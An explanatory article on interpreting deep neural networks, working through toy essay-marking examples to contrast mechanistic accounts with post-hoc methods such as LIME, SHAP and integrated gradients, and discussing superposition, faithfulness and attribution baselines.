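# Explaining Deep Neural Network Decisions: Post-hoc Explanation and Mechanistic Understanding

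## Why large neural networks are hard to interpret

A deep neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as an essay or a photograph, into an output, such as a mark or a label, by passing numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic. These networks rank videos, grade schoolwork and run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers write a training procedure that adjusts the numbers inside the network until its outputs are good enough, rather than writing the rules that connect input to output. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) states that in almost all cases developers do not understand the mechanisms that training produces.

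Interpretability research produces two kinds of account of a neural network's decisions. A post-hoc explanation relates a trained network's outputs to its inputs without making claims about the steps in between. A mechanistic account is a claim about which internal parts produced an output and how, and researchers can test it by changing those parts. These accounts are needed because people can't simply read the program in a large network, although they can in a very small one.

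### A network small enough to compute by hand

Suppose a network marks short essays from two numbers: *x*₁, the count of linking words such as "because", and *x*₂, the count of spelling errors. It has two neurons in the middle and one output:

- neuron A: *a* = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂)
- neuron B: *b* = ReLU(−*x*₁ + 2*x*₂ − 1)
- score: *s* = 3*a* − 2*b* + 1

ReLU is a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The multipliers (1, −1, −1, 2, 3, −2) are the network's weights. The added constants (0, −1 and 1) are called biases, though people usually count them among "the weights". The values *a* and *b* are activations, numbers the network computes for each input, so they change from essay to essay while the weights stay the same. A layer is a row of neurons that all take their inputs from the row before.

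An essay with four linking words and two errors gives *a* = 2, *b* = 0 and a score of 7. If the school's pass mark is 5, the essay passes. With four errors instead of two, *a* falls to 0, *b* rises to 3, and the score is −5.

Training sets the weights. Suppose a teacher gave the first essay an 8. The network's squared error is (7 − 8)² = 1, and the training program uses calculus to compute how that error would change if each weight changed slightly. For the weight of 3 on neuron A, the slope is 2 × (7 − 8) × 2 = −4, so with a step size of 0.05 the program raises the weight to 3.2, and the score moves to 7.4. The weight on neuron B stays the same because *b* was zero for this essay. Real training adjusts all the weights together, over an enormous number of examples. No one decides how many linking words should make up for a spelling error; that trade-off results from adjusting the weights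 to make the errors small.

Still, a patient reader can explain what happened when there are only nine numbers. Neuron A is active when linking words outnumber errors, and neuron B is active when there are many errors. The second essay failed because its errors switched A off and B on.

### The same arithmetic at scale

A language model applies this sort of arithmetic to text. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through the layers. In the transformer, the design behind most current chatbots, each layer has two blocks. The attention block moves information between positions in the text, and the block known as an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms each position separately. Both blocks add their results to a running total, so that, leaving out some rescaling, the numbers *h* after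 layer *ℓ* are

*h*(*ℓ*) = *h*(*ℓ* − 1) + attention output + MLP output.

In the original transformer, the MLP block computes W₂ · ReLU(W₁h + b₁) + b₂, where W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights. The essay marker above uses the same formula with two inputs, two neurons, and one output.

Large neural networks are hard to interpret partly because they have so many weights. Llama-3.1-8B, whose weights Meta has published, has about eight billion in 32 layers. Reading them aloud at one per second would take about 250 years. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) counts 86,016 MLP neurons in six of those layers, or about 459,000 in the whole model. This is a small model by current standards. Many newer models also replace each MLP block with a set of smaller "experts", sometimes 256 or more, and a router picks a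 few of them for each token, so the weights in use change from one token to the next.

### What a decision is

The decision of a classifier, a network that sorts inputs into categories, is easy to identify. It is the label or the score, together with any threshold that people apply to the score, such as a pass mark of 5.

A language model's final layer produces one score for every token in its vocabulary. Software converts the scores to probabilities, randomly picks one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the whole network again. In examples from Shilov and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B gives "essential" a probability of 0.75 as the next word after "Diagnostic services play an". After "Finally, some NGOs", the most likely next word, "are", has a probability of only 0.13, so many other continuations are possible and the same model can produce different text on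 a second run.

A chatbot writes a two-hundred-word answer in a few hundred random draws, one per token, and each draw depends on the tokens before it. Someone who asks why the chatbot gave a child certain advice might want to know why a particular word was probable, why that word happened to be drawn, or how the whole answer developed. Most current methods for tracing a model's internal computation deal with a single token. Behaviour that unfolds over many tokens is still hard to trace, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026).

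### Three sources of opacity

*How the machine 'thinks'* (Burrell, 2016) uses spam filters, credit scoring and search engines to distinguish three reasons why people cannot see inside a system. First, a company or state may deliberately keep the workings secret, often with the backing of trade-secret law. Second, most people cannot read code or matrix algebra, so they would get nothing from full disclosure. Third, the computation itself may be hard to follow, because tuning a huge number of weights together to fit the data need not produce steps of the size and kind that people use when they reason.

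The distinction matters because the remedies differ. The remedy people tend to propose is publication. If the maker of a real essay marker published every weight, the network would no longer be secret, though the company could still withhold its training data. A parent who cannot read matrix algebra would understand the network no better than before.

Work on Llama-3.1-8B comes close to testing whether secrecy or ignorance of mathematics makes large neural networks hard to interpret. The model's weights are public, and Shilov and colleagues, who work at the interpretability company Goodfire and at Imperial College London, are skilled researchers. They ran ten million prompts through the model, looking for groups of at most 128 neurons that recur together and account for its predictions. On another ten million prompts, they found such a group for 10.3%, using a loose standard that required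 the group to account for the contribution of at least one layer. When they required twelve layers, the share fell to 3.3%. Their method searches only for small groups of neurons and may miss some of those, so the result doesn't show that the other 90% is a complete mystery. But neither secrecy nor ignorance of mathematics can explain the shortfall.

Publishing a model's weights is still useful because it gives outside specialists access to the model's activations. They need this access to start interpreting the model, and a chat window doesn't provide it.

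### Neurons that respond to several things

A large neural network is hard to interpret even for a reader who has all the numbers in the computation and knows the mathematics. Size is part of the reason, but size alone would only make the work slow, because if each neuron stood for one thing, a team could label them one by one and eventually finish.

Neuroscientists once joked about a "grandmother cell", a single neuron that would fire for one's grandmother and nothing else. Later experiments on people found a neuron that responded to pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston, but it also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*, according to *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026). A more likely scheme is distributed representation, in which each concept corresponds to a combination of activations across many neurons, and each neuron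 helps represent many concepts.

Some neurons in image classifiers have a single clear function, such as detecting curves. Many others are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, so a high activation does not show which of those things was present. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reports that neurons with a single clear function seem to be rare in large language models.

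A single function can also be spread across several neurons. Shilov and colleagues found six neurons, in six different layers of Llama-3.1-8B, that promote words starting with a vowel after the article "an". Switching off all six changed the probability of the model's most likely next word by 0.42 on average, from a starting average of 0.57. Switching off any one alone had almost no effect, so testing the neurons one at a time would have suggested that none of them mattered.

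### More features than neurons

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, which means that a network represents more features than it has neurons. As a working definition, a feature is a pattern of activations that represents something, such as a topic or a spelling error. (Elhage and colleagues consider three definitions without committing to any.) In the simplest case, the pattern is a direction, which is a fixed ratio among the activations of many neurons. The network fits in the extra features by giving them directions that overlap slightly.

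Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate it with two neurons that have to represent three colours. One neuron per colour would leave a colour out. Instead, each colour gets a direction in the plane, at equal angles from the others:

- red = (1, 0)
- green = (−1/2, √3/2)
- blue = (−1/2, −√3/2)

The network stores a mixture by multiplying each colour's vector by the amount of that colour and adding the results. To read out how much red is in the mixture, it multiplies the stored pair by the red vector, entry by entry, adds the two products, and applies ReLU. It does the same for the other colours. The table shows the results for six mixtures. The two neurons here have no ReLU of their own, so their activations can be negative.

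| Amounts of red, green, blue | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Amounts read back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 0, 1, 0 | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1/3, 0, 0 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33, 0, 0 |
| 1, 2/3, 2/3 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The scheme recovers a single colour exactly. Red alone also produces readings of −1/2 for green and blue, caused by interference from the overlap, but ReLU sets these to zero. When two colours occur together, the scheme identifies them correctly but recovers them at half strength. It fails with three colours, because a dark red and a medium salmon produce the same pair of activations, as do white and black. If at most two colours occur together, each pair of activations belongs to exactly one mixture. Mathematicians call this condition sparsity, meaning that few of the possible features are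 present at once.

Neuron 1 has an activation of 0.5 when full-strength red and green appear together, and it would have the same activation for half-strength red alone. Neither neuron stands for a colour. The activations contain all the colour information, but it is encoded in directions that an interpreter who has only the activations does not know in advance.

Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce this arrangement without anyone designing it. They trained a tiny network to represent five features, some more important than others, in two dimensions. When the features were usually present together, the network represented only the two most important, each in its own dimension. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, in opposing pairs. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

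With more neurons, features can interfere less with one another. For *n* features in *d* dimensions, the largest overlap between two directions is at least √((*n* − *d*)/(*d*(*n* − 1))). This minimum is 1/2 for three colours in two dimensions, as in the example, and about 0.03 for 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions. A large network could therefore in principle hold ten times as many features as neurons, with only faint interference between any two.

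It is uncertain how much of this carries over to real language models. Elhage and colleagues called it very unclear what to generalise from their toy networks. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, and cite work by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) in which polysemantic neurons appeared even though there were enough neurons for each feature to have its own. There is also evidence that neurons are easier to interpret than often assumed. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that about 200 MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B reproduce almost all of its behaviour in matching verbs to their subjects ("the parents are", "the parent is"). That is about as compact as accounts that use sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks trained to separate features. But matching verbs to subjects is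 a narrow, well-studied task, so this result is little help in understanding how a model comes to give advice.

### Where understanding stands in late 2026

Barez and colleagues say that people do not understand how these networks work and cannot reliably control what they do. They credit the field with real progress, since researchers can now extract millions of features from a large model, trace some of the circuits (sets of connected components that carry out part of a computation), and change a model's behaviour by intervening on them. But many behaviours have no full explanation, findings often fail to hold on new kinds of input, and the finer-grained methods need too much computation to run on the largest models. One such method can take thousands of hours of processor time on a model with nine billion weights. The field also has no agreed standard for judging whether an explanation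 is right, so it is hard to tell how fast it is advancing.

The survey describes most of this as unfinished work, with no fundamental barrier. It also reports a different kind of concern, that the concepts a network uses need not match any that people have words for, and that some of its computations may have no faithful description in ordinary language. To the extent that this is true, even a complete account of the computation would lose something when put into words for a pupil or a parent.

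## What a post-hoc explanation and a mechanistic account each claim

In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) defines an explanation as an answer to a why-question. He cites findings from philosophy and psychology that people who ask why something happened usually mean why it happened rather than something else they expected. He calls what happened the fact and what the questioner expected the foil. For example, "Because she was hot" explains why Elizabeth opened the door rather than leaving it closed, but not why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning, since being hot is a reason to do either.

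The small network in the previous section gave a score of −5 to an essay with four linking words and four spelling errors, when the pass mark was 5. The pupil could ask, "Why did I fail rather than pass?" A correct answer is that the essay would have passed with two errors instead of four. Another is that it would have passed with six linking words, with a score of exactly 5. Both answers are counterfactual explanations, which describe how the input would have had to differ for the output to differ. The pupil could also ask, "Why did I fail when my friend passed?" *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) treats this as a separate type of question, because the friend actually passed, while the pupil's own pass is hypothetical. If the friend also used four linking words but made only two errors, the difference in errors fully answers the question.

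Neither answer mentions neurons. The philosopher Peter Lipton argued that contrastive questions are generally easier to answer than plain ones, because the explainer needs to know only what differs between the two cases. But some philosophers deny that every why-question has a foil. Van Bouwel and Weber, whom Miller cites, hold that people also ask plain questions because they are curious how a fact fits into the world, and that answering these questions requires an unbroken causal chain. A developer who asks how the network arrived at −5 wants something like this chain.

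Whether an answer is good also depends on what the questioner wants to do with it. The pupil wants to pass next time, and the developer may be looking for a fault. The company that sells the program might mostly want the pupil to accept the score. Miller points out that the person explaining and the person listening can have different goals, and that someone who wants to build trust may prefer a convincing explanation to the true cause. He also distinguishes explanation from justification, which gives reasons why a decision was good without necessarily describing how it was made. A teacher who reads the failed essay and writes "too many careless slips" under the score has justified the score, but the network may have failed the essay for a different reason.

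### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two properties that researchers often confuse. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to a human reader, and faithfulness is how closely it matches what the model actually does. One of their examples is a text generator that learns from explanations written by people and then writes a paragraph explaining each decision of another model. Because of this training, its paragraphs will probably read well, but nothing guarantees that they describe how the other model reached its decision. Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about explanations that are convincing but unfaithful. For example, a judge might see a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with such an explanation, and mistake the explanation for the model's real grounds.

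User studies can't settle whether an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights the words that supposedly mattered to a model's answer. When the answer is right, the system highlights random content words, and when it is wrong, random punctuation marks. People would do better with this system than without it, since highlighted commas would make them distrust the wrong answers. Yet the highlights would have no connection with the words that the model had relied on. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement has no place in tests of faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to judge an explanation would not need one. (The nine-number essay marker is an exception, since anyone can check an explanation of it by hand.)

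Faithfulness comes in degrees. An explanation is simpler than the computation it describes, so it leaves something out, and the two will disagree on some input. One example is the claim that each spelling error lowers an essay's score by three marks. For an essay with four linking words, this is right for the first two errors, which lower the network's score from 13 to 10 and then to 7, but the third lowers it by five and the fourth by seven. Jacovi and Goldberg think rejecting an explanation over one such counterexample is unproductive. They want measures of how faithful an explanation is for a particular model and task, or for a particular region of inputs, so that people can decide whether it is faithful enough to use there.

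### What would make each kind false

The claim about three marks per error is a post-hoc explanation. It describes how the score depends on the input, so anyone who can submit essays can test it without looking inside the network. The third error refutes it as a general claim.

A mechanistic account is a claim about internal causes, so it can be false even if everything it implies about inputs and outputs is true. According to the account of the failed essay, the essay's errors switched neuron A off (from 2 in the passing essay to 0) and neuron B on (from 0 to 3). A researcher can test this by intervention, changing an activation to see whether the output changes as predicted. Setting B back to 0 in the failing essay raises the score from −5 to 1, which is still a fail. Setting A back to 2 and leaving B at 3 also gives 1. The essay passes only when both are set back. An account in which B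 alone caused the failure would therefore be wrong, but a researcher could not discover this from a list of essays and scores.

### Two programs that give the same marks

Imagine that a school has two essay-marking programs, both simpler than a neural network. The rule program computes

mark = 5 + linking words − 2 × spelling errors.

The table program looks up the mark instead of calculating it. It stores 121 marks, one for each combination of zero to ten linking words and zero to ten errors, and treats any count above ten as ten. The pass mark is 5. The school tries both programs on two thousand essays, none with more than ten linking words or ten errors, and the programs agree on every one.

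| | Rule program | Table program |
|---|---|---|
| 4 linking words, 4 errors | 1 (fail) | 1 (fail) |
| 4 linking words, 2 errors | 5 (pass) | 5 (pass) |
| 14 linking words, 6 errors | 7 (pass) | 3 (fail) |
| Numbers to change so that an error costs one mark | 1 | 110 |

Within the tested range, every post-hoc explanation of one program also fits the other. Both fail an essay with four linking words and four errors, and both would have passed it with two fewer errors or four more linking words. LIME and SHAP, two widely used methods that compute explanations from inputs and outputs, would give the same numbers for both programs if they used the same altered essays within that range.

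The mechanistic accounts differ because the rule program doubles the number of errors and subtracts the result, while the table program has no step that does this. Changing the 2 in the rule to a 3 lowers the mark of every essay that contains an error, whereas changing the table's stored mark for four linking words and four errors affects only essays with exactly those counts.

The difference between the rule and the table doesn't matter to a pupil who wants to pass next week with an ordinary essay, but an ambitious essay with fourteen linking words and six errors passes under the rule and fails under the table. A teacher who had learned from the tests that every extra linking word adds a mark would predict the wrong result for the table program, and a pupil who already had ten linking words would gain nothing there by adding more. If the school decides to deduct only one mark per error,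 a programmer has to change one number in the rule program and 110 in the table program. But a typing mistake in the table spoils the marks for only one combination of linking words and errors, while a typing mistake in the rule can spoil nearly all of them.

The ambitious essay reveals the table without anyone looking inside the program. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, warn against treating the study of behaviour and the study of mechanisms as opposed, partly because careful tests of unusual cases can give evidence about which algorithm a system uses. But if the school caps the length of essays, only finitely many combinations of counts are possible, and a large enough table would agree with the rule on every essay a pupil could hand in. Comparing marks could not then distinguish the two programs, though they would still need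 different repairs.

That possibility is a problem for an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg found behind many tests of faithfulness, namely that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. They describe the assumption without defending it. Under this assumption, a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for models that make the same decisions. A method that correctly described the rule program and the large table would therefore count as unfaithful, because its explanations of the two would differ.

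Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) avoid this in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* by distinguishing two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the model's activations at each layer. Within the tested range, the formula for the mark is behaviourally faithful to both programs, but only the rule program follows the formula's steps.

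A similar choice came up in research on InceptionV1, an image classifier. Kästner and Crook's *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* describes how Chris Olah and colleagues found neurons that seemed to detect curves. The neurons might instead have responded only to a limited set of curved objects, which would have been closer to a table than a rule. When the team tested them on artificial images, the neurons still responded to curves of any colour, filled or unfilled.

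### The dispute over the word "post-hoc"

Researchers disagree about whether mechanistic accounts are post-hoc. The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) contrasts post-hoc methods, which researchers apply to a model after training, with intrinsic interpretability, where designers make the model interpretable from the start. By this definition, sparse autoencoders and interventions on internal components are post-hoc, just like LIME and SHAP.

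Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, classify methods by the kind of evidence they provide. They treat mechanistic work as a separate category because it changes internal components to find out which ones cause a behaviour. Attention weights, for example, set how much information a model takes from each position in the text, and many researchers once read them as explanations. Kadem and Zheng class that practice as post-hoc, even though the weights are internal, because the researchers only observed them. Removing one of the units that compute attention and measuring the effect on the output is mechanistic. Kadem and Zheng concede that the categories overlap, since the same picture of attention weights can be simply an observation or one step in a mechanistic analysis.

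There is little disagreement here about facts. Gao and colleagues grant that interventions describe a model's local behaviour more faithfully than other post-hoc methods do, but object that the findings are so fine-grained that researchers struggle to assemble them into an account of the whole model. Their test for intrinsic interpretability is whether the interpretable components lie on the path of the computation, so that changing them changes the output. Some neurons in ordinary models pass this test if we take it literally. For example, switching off the six neurons that Shilov and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B changed the model's predictions after "an", although nobody designed those neurons to be interpretable.

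The narrower use of "post-hoc", which excludes mechanistic accounts, is more helpful for judging an explanation. A claim about how outputs depend on inputs needs a different test from a claim about internal causes, and a reader can't tell which test to use from when the explanation was produced.

### Four conditions for a mechanistic account

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also distinguish mechanistic work from post-hoc methods. They propose that a mechanistic explanation must be model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

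A model-level explanation covers the network itself, not the larger system that contains it, such as a chatbot that samples tokens at random and may use a search tool. If a chatbot used an odd word because it happened to sample a token with a probability of 0.01, the sampling belongs to the system, and a model-level explanation would address only why the network gave the token that probability.

An explanation is "ontic" if the things it mentions really exist. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the example of a pen that supposedly fell off a desk because the aether pushed a bottle and the bottle pushed the pen. This explanation has the form of a causal story, but it isn't ontic because there is no aether. In the essay network, neurons A and B are real components. Explaining the scores by a "strictness level" that rises with the number of errors could predict them fairly well, but the explanation would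 be ontic only if some pattern of activations in the network corresponded to that level.

A causal-mechanistic explanation must trace every step from cause to effect. "The cube is heavy because it consists of tungsten atoms" refers to real things but contains no steps. "The rod expanded because metals expand when heated" cites a general law but omits the mechanism, which is that heated atoms vibrate more and so sit further apart on average, making the rod longer. "Essays with more errors get lower scores" resembles the law about metals because it also states a general pattern without the mechanism.

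Finally, an explanation is falsifiable if some possible result would count against it. The claim "Neuron B lowered the failed essay's score" implies that setting B to 0 will raise the score, so it would be false if the score stayed at −5. The claim "The network weighed up the overall quality of the essay" is not falsifiable because it is compatible with any result.

These conditions are demanding, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that some existing mechanistic explanations do less well when researchers check them layer by layer. They describe the restriction to models as a historical accident of the field. This restriction excludes much of what people want to know about chatbots, whose answers come from the whole system.

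The ontic condition may be the hardest to check, because there is no direct test of whether a feature is real. Ayonrinde and Jaburi borrow an argument from the philosophy of science. If an explanation keeps predicting the activations at every layer, and the relevant activations also behave as expected under interventions, it would be a miracle if the explanation were not roughly true. Correct outputs would not be enough for this argument, since the formula correctly predicts two thousand of the table program's marks and is still the wrong account of how the program works.

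### The case for borrowing from biology

Kästner and Crook argue that most research on explainable AI uses a divide-and-conquer strategy, with separate methods for separate questions, such as which words influenced a particular output. They accept that this helps people in particular situations. But someone deciding whether a system is safe needs to know how it will behave on untried inputs, and Kästner and Crook think that no combination of separate answers can provide this knowledge. That requires knowing the system's functional organisation, meaning its working parts and how they act together. Biologists have long experience of working this out for organisms that nobody designed, so Kästner and Crook want researchers to study complex trained networks in the same way.

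In *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, the philosopher Rabiza describes three steps of mechanistic explanation, the last of them optional. Decomposition breaks the system or its behaviour into components, localization matches each function to the part that performs it, and recomposition builds a model from what researchers have learned. The work on InceptionV1 included all three. The team traced the curve neurons back through the early layers, a circuit of about 50,000 weights, and found that simple filters combine into lines and the lines into curves. One of the researchers then used this account to set the weights of a new network by hand, and its responses closely resembled the original's.

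Kästner and Crook illustrate the value of such knowledge with CLIP, a model that matches images with text. When researchers stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Highlighting the label as the influential part of the image would not have explained why CLIP relied on it. The same research found neurons in CLIP that respond to both images and text, and knowing about them makes the mistake easy to explain and predict. The example is a good one, but it doesn't prove that outside tests would have failed. After seeing the first mistake, anyone could have tried a few more labels and predicted the next mistake. Knowing about the neurons adds a reason to expect the same mistake with labels that nobody has tried.

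One objection to the proposal is that large models are too complex for it. Kästner and Crook reply that researchers need to find patterns, many of which recur, and don't have to inspect every weight. Another objection is that biologists don't understand brains either. Kästner and Crook answer that a network is much easier to study, because researchers know all its weights and can run any experiment on it with complete precision. They are also confident that people can invent new concepts where the existing ones don't fit a network, but this reply seems weaker. Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat it as an open conjecture that people can understand the concepts that matter to a network's behaviour, and say that mechanistic research can't succeed unless some version of the conjecture is true.

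Another question is whether a neural network is a mechanism at all. Rabiza quotes the philosopher Stuart Glennan, who defines a mechanism as a complex system that produces a behaviour through the interaction of its parts according to causal laws. Strict versions of this view require an account of the physical parts at every level, but a neural network is a mathematical object, and the computers that run it usually do matrix arithmetic without any physical neurons. Rabiza answers that an account of a network can be a "mechanism sketch", which deliberately leaves out the hardware. The same computation can run on different chips, and the choice of chip rarely helps explain why a model made a decision. An exception would be a self-driving car whose processor was too slow to recognise an obstacle in time.

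Rabiza thinks that accounts of this kind could serve different audiences, because mechanisms contain smaller mechanisms. A developer could use the detailed levels to find an error, and a layperson could read a simplified description of the upper ones. But he cautions that knowing what each part does doesn't guarantee knowing the rule the whole network follows, and that some features may be too subtle for people to recognise. Even a correct account takes some technical knowledge to follow, and he says more studies are needed to learn how well different groups of people understand such explanations.

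## Explanations computed from inputs and outputs

A teacher who wants to know why a program gave an essay 9 points may not have access to the program's weights or any use for a diagram of its neurons. She can still use post-hoc methods to learn how the score depends on the essay. LIME, Shapley values and integrated gradients all produce attributions, which are numbers for how much each part of an input contributed to the output. Another method searches for counterfactual explanations.

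Suppose an essay-marking model considers only whether an essay is long and whether it has rare words, and gives these marks:

| | Common words | Rare words |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 4 | 5 |
| Long | 6 | 9 |

A model gives a score of 9 to a pupil's long essay with rare words. Length adds two points to an essay with common words and four points to one with rare words, because the model adds two extra points for the combination. An attribution method has to assign length a single number, and there is more than one reasonable way to choose it.

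### LIME: a simple model that fits nearby

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which stands for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". Their idea was that a model may be too complicated to describe as a whole and still behave simply around one particular input. For a text, the method has four steps:

1. Make many altered copies of the text by deleting words at random.
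2. Run the model on each copy and record its output, *f*(*z*).
3. Give each copy a weight that falls with its distance *D* from the original, π(*z*) = exp(−*D*²/σ²), where the user chooses σ.
4. Find the simple model *g*, usually a weighted sum of a few words, that minimises Σ π(*z*) (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))².

The explanation consists of the weights in *g*. In the essay example there are only four possible versions, so there is no need to sample. Suppose that the pupil's own essay has a weight of 1, the two versions with one change have a weight of 1/3, and the version with both changes has 1/9. The best fit is then

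*g* = 2.875 + 3.5 × length + 2.5 × rare words,

where each variable is 1 if the essay has the property and 0 if not. This formula gives the pupil's essay 8.875, which is close to 9. With equal weights for all four versions, length would get 3 points and rare words 2. With almost all the weight on the pupil's own essay, the results approach 4 and 3. None of these is a mistake. They describe the model over wider or narrower neighbourhoods of the essay, and nothing in the method determines which neighbourhood is right.

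A LIME explanation is therefore only a claim that, close to this input, a simple formula gives roughly the same outputs as the model. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that users can measure how well the formula fits on the altered copies. If the model's behaviour is complicated even near the input, there may be no simple formula that fits well. The explanation's usefulness also depends on the choice of parts. For example, a classifier might label a photograph "retro" because of its sepia tint, which no list of important patches would reveal.

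LIME is well suited to detecting when a model relies on irrelevant features. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to sort newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism", and it correctly classified 94% of the posts it had not seen in training. That accuracy alone gave no reason to suspect a problem, but LIME showed that the classifier's prediction for one post rested on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class.

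### Shapley values: dividing up the difference

In the early 1950s the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out a way to divide the winnings of a group among its members. The members join one at a time, and each receives credit for the amount they add to the total. Because this amount can depend on who is already there, Shapley averaged it over every possible order of joining. When researchers use the method to explain a model, the members are the parts of the input and the winnings are the model's output.

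The pupil's essay has two properties and so two possible orders, starting from a short essay with common words:

| Order | Points added by length | Points added by rare words |
|---|---|---|
| Length first | 6 − 4 = 2 | 9 − 6 = 3 |
| Rare words first | 9 − 5 = 4 | 5 − 4 = 1 |
| Average | 3 | 2 |

The Shapley values are 3 for length and 2 for rare words, and they add up to the five points that separate the pupil's essay from the starting point. For an input with *n* parts, the general formula for part *i* is

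φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)],

where the sum runs over every set *S* of the other parts, |*S*| is the number of parts in the set, and *v*(*S*) is the model's output when only those parts are present. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the parts in *S* come before *i*.

Removing a property can lower the score by more than its Shapley value. Length contributed 3 points, but a short version of the essay would have scored 5, not the 6 a pupil might expect, because removing length also removes the two-point bonus for the combination. Removing rare words alone would lower the score by 3 points, not 2. The two losses add up to 7, more than the whole five-point difference, because each includes the full bonus. Shapley values avoid counting the bonus twice by giving half of it to each property. This makes them suitable for dividing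 up a total, but not for predicting how a shorter essay would have scored.

Several researchers used Shapley values to explain predictions before Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, presented their version, called SHAP. They showed that LIME and five other methods all have the same form, a constant plus one number for each part of the input, and that only Shapley values combine this form with three properties:

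- Local accuracy: the constant and the attributions add up exactly to the model's output.
- Missingness: a part that is absent from the input gets zero.
- Consistency: if the model changes so that a part adds at least as much as before in every combination, its attribution does not fall.

The LIME fit above lacks local accuracy, since it gives 8.875 instead of 9. Lundberg and Lee found that LIME's procedure produces Shapley values if each version with *k* of the *M* parts present has the weight (*M* − 1) / [C(*M*, *k*) × *k* × (*M* − *k*)], where C(*M*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* parts out of *M*. This weight is infinite when all the parts are present or none are, so the fitted formula has to give exactly 9 for the pupil's essay and 4 for the starting point. The best formula that does so is 4 + 3 × length + 2 × rare words. Its result is one point too high for each of the two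 essays in between.

### What the baseline changes

The five points in the example are the difference between the pupil's essay and a short essay with common words. This reference input is called the baseline. It does the same job as the foil in Miller's account of why-questions, because the Shapley values explain why the essay got 9 rather than 4. A different baseline gives different values for the same essay and the same model:

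| Baseline | Its mark | Length | Rare words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, common words | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Long, common words | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Short, rare words | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Average over all four kinds of essay | 6 | 1.75 | 1.25 |

If the baseline essay is already long, length gets an attribution of zero, however much it raises the score. The last row averages the attributions over all four kinds of essay as baselines, assuming a class handed in equal numbers of each. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) argues that an average output is a more intuitive baseline than a single reference input, which can be arbitrary. But the average depends on which essays go into it, so the pupil's attributions would change if she moved to another class. Another baseline sets every input variable to zero, which *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* (2020) describes as standard practice.

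Lundberg and Lee's own definition handles absent parts differently, by averaging the model's output over the inputs that share the known parts. Suppose a model marks essays only on length, giving 4 to short ones and 6 to long ones, and that half the essays in a class are short with common words and half are long with rare words. The average mark is 5, but among essays with rare words it is 6, because all of them are long. For a long essay with rare words, this definition therefore gives length and rare words half a point each, although vocabulary has no effect on the mark. A pupil who read this explanation might fill the next essay with rare words and gain nothing. If the baseline were a short essay with common words, length would get 2 points and rare words 0.

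This also happens with real data. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) trained a model to predict the progress of diabetes from ten variables, but the model used only three. When they averaged over matching patients, the other seven also received credit. They concluded that the proof that Shapley values are unique settles little in practice, because it assumes *v*(*S*) is already defined, and researchers can define it in many ways.

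Programs that compute SHAP often fill in the absent parts independently of the present ones. This avoids giving credit to variables that the model ignores, but it tests the model on unlikely combinations, such as a two-sentence essay with thirty rare words. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, Sawant and Krejčí (2026) list this assumption that inputs are independent among the main weaknesses of both SHAP and LIME.

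### Integrated gradients: adding up slopes

A gradient is the rate at which the output changes when an input variable changes slightly. Training uses gradients for weights, and the same calculus works for inputs. But the gradient at the input itself is a poor attribution. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a network whose output rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1 and then stays level. The gradient is zero at *x* = 2, so *x* would get no credit, even though raising it from the baseline of 0 raised the output from 0 to 1.

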